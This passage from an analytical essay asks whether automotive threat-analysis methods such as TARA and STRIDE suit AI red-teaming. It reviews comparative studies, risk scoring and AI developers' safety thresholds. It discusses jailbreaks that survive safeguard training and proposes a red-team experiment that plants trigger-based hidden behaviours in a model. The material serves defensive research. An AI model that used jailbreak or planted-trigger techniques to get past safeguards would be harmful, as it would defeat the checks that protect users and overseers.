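Car makers can often close an attack path. In the truck example, requiring signed software reduced the risk value from 4 to 1. But training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave many variations of it working. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool image classifiers and have made little progress on a fix.

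Some dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds software flaws for an intruder can also find them for a company that wants to repair them, so removing the ability would also harm defenders. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot add safeguards to other people's copies.

Sinha and colleagues answer that security specialists have dealt with such weaknesses before. No general patch exists for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to exchange routes, is insecure but too widespread to replace. Defenders patch the exploits they know about, make attacks harder and add layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it, much as security databases separate types of flaw from particular vulnerabilities.

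This is a good answer to the claim that unpatchable flaws make security methods useless, but it does not make the last step of a TARA work for models. In that step, engineers recalculate the risk after choosing a defence. They can say what an attacker would need to get past signed software, but if they add another filter to a model, they have to run new tests to find out how much harder an attack has become, and those tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to try.

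### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of threat analysis can accept most of these points and analyse the deployed system instead of the bare model. A team can draw that system's components, including user accounts, filters, databases and tools. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest route through a system, whether or not it involves AI, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. For example, a company could prevent its customer-service model from issuing refunds above a fixed amount without knowing every sentence that might persuade the model to try.

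The reply works well for one product with fixed permissions. It is less helpful when a developer sells model access to thousands of companies, each with its own tools, and it hardly applies to a model that anyone can download and modify. In misuse, most of the attack path also lies outside the deployed system. For example, the developer can analyse how an intruder gets code from the model, but has no diagram of the hospital systems where the intruder will use it.

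Another reply is that analysts can write damage scenarios without a component diagram. A team can judge that a long hospital outage would be worse than a defaced website without knowing how the model works internally. Wisakanto and colleagues show how a team might then organise hazards around capabilities, knowledge and access instead of parts. This preserves the half of a TARA that rates impact, but the other half still needs an account of what the model contributes to an attack.

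A team could obtain that account by rating each attack path twice, with and without the model. The attack-potential scale in ISO/SAE 21434 makes this possible, although the standard does not describe the procedure. The attack through the truck manufacturer's server scored 30 points, which meant very low feasibility. If a model cut the time needed from six months to one and allowed a proficient attacker to do an expert's work, elapsed time would fall from 17 points to 4 and expertise from 6 to 3, for a new total of 14. Feasibility would rise to medium, and the model's uplift would be 16 points.

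With two ratings, a team could also see when an attack was already easy, which the uplift figure alone would not show. But the calculation would be reliable only if someone measured how much time and expertise the model saves, because the biology trials suggest that informed guesses could be badly wrong.

### How car makers handle learned components

Cars increasingly contain AI, so the automotive industry has also had to deal with learned components. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions. One of its examples is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. Although it is about safety rather than the attacks covered by ISO/SAE 21434, both documents involve connecting a component's behaviour to harm on the road.

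ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis out of the document because engineers already do it for the whole vehicle under other standards. The engineers then derive safety requirements for the learned component, check its data, test it, and write an argument that it is safe enough in that vehicle. After release, they collect data from the road and may have to retrain the component and approve it again.

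If the truck's control unit contained a learned component, engineers could start from the danger of losing power on a motorway. They might require that the component never cut power above a certain speed, and add a conventional program to enforce that rule. They would not have to explain every decision the component made.

This supports the advice to analyse the surrounding system, but it also supports Khlaaf. The method works because a vehicle gives the component a defined job, and a general-purpose model has no surrounding system to do that until somebody builds a product with it. Even for cars, ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly, so it offers principles for a project-specific argument instead. In February 2026 ISO moved the document to the stage it uses for standards that need revision.

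### What would show that the template transfers

A fair trial would have two teams separately apply the template to the same deployed AI system. If the template works, they should define the item in much the same way, name most of the same damage scenarios and give them similar ratings. Large differences would suggest that the template only formats the analysts' personal opinions.

The ratings should also make predictions that can be tested. A team could rate the feasibility of attack paths with and without a new model, then compare its ratings with the results of an uplift study. After release, the developer could check whether serious misuse followed paths in the analysis, as Grimm and colleagues recommend for newly discovered weaknesses in vehicles. Testers could also try attacks that the developer had not seen when it chose its defences, and measure whether feasibility fell as far as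 the analysis predicted.

Each of these checks needs a comparison team of similar skill that works for the same number of hours without the template. If that team finds as many serious problems, the template has added only paperwork. The sceptics would have an even stronger case if teams using the template had to rewrite their item definition after every round of testing, because the analysis is supposed to start from that definition, not produce it.

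## Which order finds more serious threats: the evidence from comparative studies

Tuma and colleagues compared the two orders of analysis at two companies in the car industry, though they did not test ISO/SAE 21434 itself. At each company, two teams analysed the same system. One used STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end, while the other used eSTRIDE and ranked the assets at the start. The eSTRIDE teams found 23 high-priority threats in total, and the STRIDE teams found 10. This favours ranking assets first, but the result comes from only four teams, and the margin depends on how one counts time, people and vague reports.

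### Two companies and four teams

The first company makes trucks, buses and construction equipment and has more than 100,000 employees. Its teams analysed the phone-update system behind the truck example. The second company is younger and smaller and develops self-driving technology. Its teams analysed a test rig that feeds simulated sensor data to a driving component and measures how the component performs. The teams' diagrams averaged 42 elements at the first company and 56 at the second.

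Fifteen people took part, including two students who only observed. At the first company, three people used STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE, including a trainee. At the second, each team had three working members. Most participants at the first company had security training or considered themselves experts, while those at the second were novices. Five of the seven people at the first company and seven of the eight at the second had never taken part in a threat analysis session.

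The trial took three days within one week. Sessions lasted three hours at the first company and about five at the second. The teams spent the first day learning their technique. On the second day they drew their diagrams and could start looking for threats, and on the third they finished the analysis. The researchers watched every session and answered the novices' questions about procedure, but did not contribute to the analysis.

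Katja Tuma then marked the reports. She counted a threat as correct if the team put it in the right place on the diagram, described a realistic attack or a real weakness, and did not contradict its own assumptions. If a report was too vague to judge, she counted it as incorrect. The researchers also rated each threat's priority as high, medium or low, and discussed unclear cases with experts from the companies.

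### What the teams found

The rates in the last two rows of the table follow from the published counts and times.

| | First company, STRIDE | First company, eSTRIDE | Second company, STRIDE | Second company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working members | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
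| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| High-priority threats per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| High-priority threats per person-hour | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

The two techniques led the teams to different threats. At the first company, the teams found 19 distinct threats in total, but only six appeared in both analyses. The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. The six threats that only the STRIDE team found were medium or low priority. The eSTRIDE team missed three of these because it treated similar parts of the diagram as one, and dismissed the other three as infeasible.

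At the second company, the teams found 58 distinct threats, including 14 that both teams found. Seventeen of the 58 were high priority. The eSTRIDE team found 15 of these, and the STRIDE team found six, including two that the eSTRIDE team missed.

Both teams probably missed other threats. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that turn up in both. The same calculation for the second company's high-priority threats gives 6 × 15 / 4 = 22.5 in total, which suggests that both teams missed five or six. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. The true number is higher if some threats were obvious to everyone, and lower if the techniques led the teams to look in different places.

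The STRIDE teams' rankings were not very reliable. At the first company, 73% of their priorities matched the researchers' ratings, and the researchers raised another 20%, mostly from medium to high. At the second company, only 32% matched. The threats the novices found were real, but the researchers lowered half of their priorities from high to medium.

Even after ranking the assets, analysts still needed to rank the threats. The second company's eSTRIDE list had no final ranking, and 17 of its 32 correct threats were of medium or low priority. Engineers who received that list would not know which 15 threats to fix first.

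### Time and team size

The eSTRIDE teams did not find serious threats sooner than the STRIDE teams. At the first company, the eSTRIDE team spent two hours and 20 minutes adding priorities and assumptions to its diagram. It found one high-priority threat on the day it drew the diagram, while discussing the assets, and the rest the next day. The STRIDE team began looking for threats after an hour and found most of its high-priority threats on the first day. Tuma and colleagues could not record the sessions at the second company but informally noticed a similar pattern.

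This complicates the argument that ranking first suits people who are short of time. Ranking takes time, and a team benefits from it only if enough time remains to search. Tuma and colleagues suggest starting at the system's outer boundary and working inwards to find serious threats earlier, because many of the high-priority threats were at the boundary. A STRIDE team could do the same without ranking any assets.

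Team size also affects the comparison. At the first company, the eSTRIDE team found about 50% more high-priority threats per hour, but it had an extra member and worked 80 minutes longer. Its advantage per person-hour was only about 11%, and it found fewer correct threats overall per person-hour (0.63 against 1.04). At the second company, the teams were the same size, and the eSTRIDE team found three times as many high-priority threats per person-hour. Nearly all the evidence that eSTRIDE is more efficient therefore comes from the second company's two teams, both made up of novices.

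But the figures per person-hour may be unfair to eSTRIDE. The first company's STRIDE team finished about an hour early. It had simplified its diagram by merging data flows and removing three data stores and an external entity, and it believed it was done although it had missed four serious threats. Another hour would have helped only if the team had known to keep looking. Tuma and colleagues mention in an earlier report on the first company that one member had also arrived half an hour late that day.

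### Doubts about the result

The strict marking could have changed the outcome at the first company. Of the STRIDE team's 15 incorrect threats, 13 were too vague to judge. If five of those were real and high priority, the STRIDE team would have found nine serious threats to the eSTRIDE team's eight. The reports don't show whether they were. The marking had less effect at the second company, where most of the errors were duplicates (6 of 12 for STRIDE and 12 of 14 for eSTRIDE). For example, one team listed both an attacker who sends data from anywhere in the world and an attacker who pretends to be an operator, which is a special case of the first.

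Tuma helped invent eSTRIDE, watched the teams work, and then marked their reports, so the marking was not blind. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, which they tried to reduce by reviewing the doubtful cases with company experts. The experts never argued that a threat marked as incorrect was real, and they disagreed with the researchers about only two priorities.

Those discussions would not remove a bias that the researchers and the experts shared. Both may have thought of a serious threat as one that endangers an important asset, and eSTRIDE depends on the same idea. If so, the eSTRIDE teams were searching for threats likely to be rated highly, whether or not those threats would do the most harm in practice.

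The counts also cannot show whether serious threats lie near high-priority assets, as eSTRIDE assumes, because they include only threats that at least one team reported. Nor do they show why the second company's eSTRIDE team missed two serious threats. The threats may have been far from the assets the team had chosen, which would make the assumption wrong in those cases, or the team may have overlooked threats close to those assets.

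It is also unclear whether the order of analysis produced the difference, since eSTRIDE also changes how analysts search. At the first company, the eSTRIDE team's transcript is about two-thirds longer than the STRIDE team's, and its members spent more of their time on how attacks would work and whether they were feasible. The STRIDE team could not find an attack or a weakness at the points where the eSTRIDE team found its extra serious threats, but it might have done so with more discussion. A company could ask for more discussion under either technique, although Tuma and colleagues warn that arguments about feasibility can also stall an analysis. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* notes that earlier experiments had not examined how to help people judge whether a threat is valid.

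### How much teams differ when they use the same technique

Any two teams' results may differ because of how well their members work together, and experiments with more teams show how large such differences can be. Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato had 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system in 27 teams. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element, and 13 used STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts examine pairs of connected elements instead of single ones. Neither variant ranks harms first, so the experiment tests how much of the system analysts consider at each step, not the order in which they work.

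Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 students in 22 teams. They compare both sets of results:

| | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
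| Share of reported threats that were correct | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

A different variant did slightly better in each experiment, but none of the differences in speed or accuracy was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but could not show that they were. They report that the variants differed significantly in recall, the share of existing threats that a team finds, in the original experiment, while Tuma and colleagues report no significant difference.

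In the replication, the 12 teams that used STRIDE per element each found between zero and ten correct threats. In 34 of the 66 possible pairs of these teams, one team found at least twice as many as the other. A twofold difference between two teams is therefore weak evidence that one technique finds more threats than another.

The car industry trial is stronger evidence than a single pair of teams would be, because eSTRIDE came out ahead at both companies. If the trial's teams varied as much as the students did, luck alone would put eSTRIDE ahead by a factor of two or more at both companies about 7% of the time (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Professionals may vary less, which would make luck a less likely explanation. However, the students' figures cover all correct threats, and counts of serious threats are smaller, so chance affects them more.

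Initial results in this field have also failed to replicate before. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which a visual method of risk assessment found threats more effectively than a textual one. When researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods were statistically equivalent.

### How complete STRIDE is in practice

The main argument for listing threats first is that analysts are less likely to miss something. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how much student teams miss. Ten teams used STRIDE on a newspaper publisher's system. Two experts had listed the attacks in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system, and they checked each team's report against that list.

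On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. Four teams from the following year's class analysed a version of the system with login and access controls and did about the same, with 76% correct and 31% found. The first ten teams needed an average of 33 minutes to identify each correct threat, not counting write-up time.

One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52, so a team can be thorough with STRIDE, but the method does not ensure it. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the technique's difficulty as easy or normal, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

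These figures weaken the case for STRIDE's completeness. The teams in this study overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. A STRIDE team may miss as many threats as an eSTRIDE team leaves out on purpose, without knowing which ones it missed. An eSTRIDE team that gave availability a low priority would also have skipped the denial-of-service threats, but it would have recorded that decision, and a reviewer could have questioned it.

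Scandariato and colleagues did not rate the threats' severity, so their study cannot show which omissions are worse. The students may have missed mostly trivial threats. The measure also overstates completeness, because it covers only attacks in the catalogue.

### A risk-first method in daily use

Finding threats matters only if somebody then prevents an attack. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied a risk-first method in everyday use at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017 they taught 25 of its 67 staff Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. Analysts start from their organisation's objective and identify the one asset on which everything else depends. They work out what that asset needs in order to function, what could make each of those things fail, and who or what could cause the failure. Then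 they write a defence plan.

After an hour of training, each person applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. Two senior leaders judged the results. They accepted 22 of the 25 choices of central asset and thought 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats. Stevens and colleagues had included an invented participant to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

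The plans contained 147 measures. Participants said that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and 36% were already in place. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 people were using the method regularly. Within 120 days, defences from the plans had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three weaknesses in web servers. The organisation had put these defences in places it had not been watching before, so the benefits probably came from the plans.

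This is better evidence of practical value than a count of threats would be, but it is weak evidence about which order works better. Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, and the staff had never used a threat-modelling method before, so they might have found the same gaps by going through a diagram with STRIDE. The staff started from different assets depending on their jobs. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a technical tool such as a firewall, while four of the six support staff chose something like funding or relationships with other agencies. A risk-first team of only technicians could easily overlook non-technical assets like these.

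### An experiment for AI red-teaming

All these studies concern vehicles, ordinary software or office networks. Comparing the two orders in AI red-teaming would require an experiment that avoids the main weaknesses of the car industry trial. The design proposed below uses illustrative numbers.

Every team would test the same AI system, such as an office assistant that can read email, run code and search a customer database. The organisers would run it on isolated computers and give each team the same description of it. Teams would have equal numbers of people, hours and attempts, and time spent on ranking would count. The organisers would assign teams at random to one of three methods:

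| Method | When the team ranks harms | What it searches |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before testing | Only the highest-ranked harms |
| B | Before testing | Every area, starting with the highest-ranked |
| C | After testing | Every area, in random order |

Methods A and B differ only in coverage, and B and C differ only in order, so the experiment could separate the effects of coverage and order, which eSTRIDE changes together. If A and B both did better than C, ranking early would be useful in itself. If only A did better, the benefit would come from reduced coverage. A fourth group of equally skilled testers, working without a prescribed method, could show whether any of the three is worth the effort.

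Before the experiment, a separate panel would rank the harms that the system could cause. The organisers would then plant 12 serious failures and 30 minor ones, so that they know what there is to find. Six of the serious failures would be in areas that the panel ranked high and six in areas that it ranked low, to test the assumption that serious problems lie where people expect them. In place of a dangerous capability, the organisers could train the model to reveal something harmless, such as the recipe for an invented substance, only to users who ask in a certain way.

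In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) plan an experiment on ordinary software in which half of the participants look for threats on a given diagram and the other half rank a finished list. The AI experiment could also separate poor searching from poor ranking by adding a group that ranks the planted failures from written descriptions. If that group ranked them well but the teams using method A still missed them, the teams' searching was the problem.

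The judges should have no stake in any method and should not know which one a team used. Two of them would rate each report independently, as in the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study, when the two experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. Vague reports would go back to the team for clarification before anyone rated them, which would avoid the problem of the 13 unclear threats. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, the judges would also repeat each attack 20 times and record how often it worked. Teams would log the time of every discovery so the organisers could see which method was ahead after a quarter or half of the time.

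The experiment would need far more than four teams. In Mbaka and Tuma's replication, teams found 5.6 correct threats on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If AI red teams varied by the same amount, an 80% chance of detecting a 50% improvement (2.8 more threats) would require about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3.5/2.8)² ≈ 25 teams per method, or 75 in total. Fewer teams would be needed if each tested two systems, using a different method for each, but people who have just ranked harms for one system may keep doing so on the next. Stevens and colleagues tested only one method partly because of such learning effects.

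Which method finds more serious failures would still depend on where those failures occur in real systems. Suppose teams using method A found 80% of the serious failures in highly ranked areas and 10% of those elsewhere, while teams using method C found 40% in both. Method A would find more overall only if more than about 43% of real serious failures were in the highly ranked areas, since (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.43. The organisers choose that share when they plant the failures, so the experiment cannot measure it. Developers would have to estimate it from serious incidents after release, by checking how highly they had ranked each harm beforehand.

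## Whether harms and attack paths can be ranked reliably in advance

A ranking saves time only if serious problems are more common near the top of the list than elsewhere. How accurate it needs to be depends on how long the team has for testing.

### How good a ranking has to be

Suppose a system has 1,000 attack paths, 50 of them serious, and each path takes an hour to examine. One team examines the paths in random order. Another spends 40 hours ranking them and keeps the top 200, which include 40 of the serious ones.

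With 200 hours, the team that doesn't rank finds 10 serious paths on average. The ranking team has 160 hours left for testing, and one in five paths on its shortlist is serious, so it finds 32.

| Total hours | Serious paths found without ranking | Serious paths found with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 53 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 32 |
| 240 | 12 | 40 |
| 800 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 |

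Random search overtakes only after 800 hours, because the ranking team threw away ten serious paths and never looks at them.

The general condition depends on two properties of the ranking. One is r, the share of serious paths that it keeps, here 0.8. The other is its lift, L, which is how many times more common serious paths are on the shortlist than on the full list, here 20% / 5% = 4. If ranking takes R hours, the ranking team starts late but then finds serious paths L times as fast. After B hours in total it is ahead if (B − R) × L > B. It stays ahead until random search has covered a share r of all N paths. Ranking therefore pays when

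R × L / (L − 1) < B < r × N,

which in this example means between 53 and 800 hours.

A team with little time can benefit from quite a poor ranking. With 200 hours, its shortlist needs to contain only 13 of the 50 serious paths, and a shortlist drawn at random would contain 10. A ranking team can also avoid the permanent loss by going on to the 800 discarded paths after finishing its shortlist. Random search then doesn't overtake it until about 987 hours.

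But the model counts all serious paths equally. Suppose one of them is far worse than the other 49 together. In 200 hours, random search has a 20% chance of examining it. The ranking team has an 80% chance if the path is on its shortlist, and no chance otherwise. So ranking is better only if the shortlist has more than a 25% chance of including that path. A ranking that keeps 80% of ordinary serious paths could easily fall below 25% for a path to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

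### One car attack, four ratings

The two simpler example scales in ISO/SAE 21434 rate every physical attack very low. The points scale can distinguish a weak design from a strong one, but Breier and Hou show that its results also depend heavily on factors unrelated to the design.

In one of their examples, an attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at a control unit's chip while the chip is checking whether its software is genuine. If the pulse disrupts the check, the unit may accept altered software. The attack gets all four possible ratings:

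| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Window of opportunity | Equipment | Total and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, on their own vehicle or a spare unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27, very low |
| Repeats a published attack on someone else's vehicle | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21, low |
| Repeats it in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15, medium |
| Repeats it on their own vehicle or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11, high |

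Every row has the same chip and scores zero for knowledge of the item. With a major impact, the risk value could be anything from 1 to 4. The medium and low feasibility ratings span only six and five points, while publication of an attack can change the total by up to 16 points and the attacker's access by up to 10.

Easy attacks are rated more consistently. Reading a chip through an open debug port scores between 3 and 13 in the same comparison, and every score in that range counts as high feasibility. The scale is least stable for difficult attacks, where a team most needs to know whether it can safely skip the test.

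Breier and Hou also looked at ten successful published attacks on automotive components. The two simpler scales rate all ten very low, which gives each a risk value of at most 2. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risks of 3 or more. A company with that threshold would have ignored all ten attacks if it used either scale. In the search model, r would be zero for these attacks. But the sample contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how often a very low rating is wrong.

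Other specialists have criticised the points scale. Greiner and colleagues, who work in the industry and are cited by Breier and Hou, report that its results are inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor fails to separate remote attacks from physical ones, and replaced expert judgement of it with a simulation. Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the effort of attacking the machine-learning models in self-driving cars.

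Smart card certifiers deal with part of the problem by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. AI testers could do the same for jailbreaks, because finding one may take an expert weeks, but anyone can reuse it once it is public.

Breier and Hou propose that car makers rate how feasible an attack is for someone repeating it, and assume a component has no resistance until they have evidence that it does. This is cautious, but it makes the ratings less useful for setting priorities. In their worked example, every physical attack rated without such evidence comes out as highly feasible. They therefore leave feasibility out when deciding which components need tests, and consider how bad the damage would be, whether the attack reaches beyond one vehicle or defeats a control that others depend on, and whether anyone has published a similar attack.

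### What risk matrices do to a ranking

Even with accurate ratings, a team can lose information when it combines them. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher value, and that it can do worse than chance if the worst harms are also the least likely.

In the truck example, the severe but barely feasible server attack got a risk value of 2, and the dongle attack got 4. Suppose the server attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would stop 300 trucks, while the dongle attack has a 50% chance and would stop one. The expected number of trucks stopped per year is 3 for the server attack and 0.5 for the dongle attack, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk first, and it would do worse than random ordering on a list containing only pairs like this.

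The reversal happens because "severe" has no upper limit, so the matrix gives 300 trucks and 30,000 trucks the same severity rating. This matters more for dangerous capabilities, where the worst outcomes may be thousands of times larger than others rated severe. Multiplying probability by damage avoids the reversal but requires a probability estimate, and if that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the product.

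### Path dominance

Analysts can sometimes compare two attack paths without scoring either. The test by Breier and Hou that kept the server attack on the truck team's list works this way, and they call it path dominance. If C is the set of damage scenarios that a path can cause, and v is its list of levels for the five factors, path P′ dominates path P when

C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) on every factor.

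If P′ is no harder than P on any factor, any sensible scale will rate P′ at least as feasible as P. The team therefore only has to know which path is harder on each factor, not by how many points.

The team's next step depends on whether it can remove the easier path. Suppose an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring a chip's power consumption, but could also read it through an open debug port. The port dominates the power measurement only until someone closes it, which Breier and Hou call remediable dominance. The team should close the port first and then reassess the power measurement, which may then be the easiest path left.

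Dominance is inherent if no fix within the item would remove the easier path. For example, an attacker might use electrical faults to make a control unit restart repeatedly, but flooding the unit's network with messages has the same effect and is no harder. The network's protocol allows flooding, so protecting the chip from faults would not stop the attacker. Breier and Hou also treat dominance as inherent when a company has formally accepted the risk of the easier path.

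Dominance is a safer reason to drop a path than a low score, but it applies to few pairs. If the five factors varied independently and without ties, one path would be at least as easy as the other on all five in only 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of pairs. Real factors tend to rise together, which makes dominance more common, but the easier path must also cause all the damage the harder one does. Of the eight paths in the worked example, dominance justifies postponing two and dropping one.

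### Does the model add anything?

AI developers make a similar argument when they say that a model gives people nothing they could not already get elsewhere. If a textbook dominates the model as a source of help with a poison, the developer can reasonably test something else, because the developer can't take the textbook out of circulation. The comparison with path dominance is an analogy, but it makes the argument stricter, because the textbook must require no more time or expertise than the model. A model that answers follow-up questions may save a novice weeks even if every fact it gives is in print.

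Zhang and colleagues gave novices sets of biology problems. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI models did better than experts who had only the internet. For these tasks, the fact that the information was online was not a reason to ignore the models.

The argument is weaker still when the alternative is another company's model, because that model's developer could end the dominance by adding safeguards, though the company making the comparison could not. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution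 is small.

Under the formal definition, two equally capable models dominate each other. A car maker with two attack paths that dominate each other would have both on one list and keep one, but two AI developers have separate lists, so each could drop its own model's path by pointing to its competitor's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and that this could let standards fall collectively.

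### What forecasters expected of novices

Testers can sometimes check a feasibility estimate directly. Before their laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues estimated how many people in each group would finish the core sequence of tasks. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) also made predictions.

| | Internet only | With AI models |
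|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters' figure for the internet group was fairly close. Their 12% rate implied about 9 successes among 76 people, and there were 5. Their figure for the group with AI models was much too high, implying about 21 successes among 77 people when there were 4.

They may still have been partly right about the size of the effect. Their predictions imply that models would multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The trial is better evidence that people overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model than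 that the models were useless.

The trial also showed that people can misjudge which steps are hard. In the internet-only group, 55.3% managed to grow cells, which had seemed likely to be difficult because scientists usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. A red team that had planned its tests around growing cells would have focused on the wrong step.

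Knowledge tests would not have corrected the mistake. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers, OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

The choice of task can change where biology ranks. A team that ranked risks using only the computer-based problems from Zhang and colleagues would place help for novices much higher than a team that saw only the laboratory results.

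The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they learned the laboratory results and saw one another's predictions. This suggests that evidence can reduce disagreement, though estimates based on the same trial may also share its limitations. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A team that knows the uplift precisely therefore still has a lot to estimate before it can rank the risk.

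### Thresholds that are hard to place

Safety frameworks often turn a ranking into thresholds, requiring stronger safeguards for a model with a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework. His personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high.

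Claude Opus 4 was in that zone. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line between low and high risk.

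The safeguards were a reasonable response, and they resemble the car rule that gives no credit for untested resistance. But if many risks stay in the grey zone for months, a red team cannot use thresholds to decide which to examine first. Anthropic instead made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the potential consequences.

The thresholds have changed often. According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt in October 2024, because the abilities it had described did not justify the stronger safeguards. It added a threshold for AI research at the same time, split it in March 2025, and revised it in February, April and July 2026. Under the July revision, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic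 acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some of these changes are improvements, and a policy that never changed would be worse. But the changes also show that a developer with years of practice could not define in advance what it was looking for. Most developers' definitions are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept, and finds that many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

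A developer also has reasons to prefer finding that its model has not crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund relay the company's own argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Removing the automatic consequences weakens that incentive, but the company still judges its own models.

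Outside reviewers do not always agree with those judgements. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe as very low, and METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support that rating. This finding does not mean the risk was high.

Another dispute concerns Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. In an independent review, MCNAIR points out that the human tests behind this judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If three people independently try to get dangerous help from a model and all fail, the result rules out, at the usual 5% level, only a success rate above about 63% per person. If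 ten people try and all fail, the limit is about 26%.

Ratings can also be wrong because they assume a defence is working when it is not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anyone who rated misuse by contractors as difficult during that time because Anthropic had filters would have been relying on a defence that was not running.

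### Is severity easier to rank than feasibility?

On this evidence, severity is a better basis than feasibility for an early ranking. Whether the attacker owns the truck can alone change the feasibility rating from low to high, but it does not change the damage from altered software. Similarly, the harm from a deadly epidemic does not depend on which biology trial is the better guide to feasibility.

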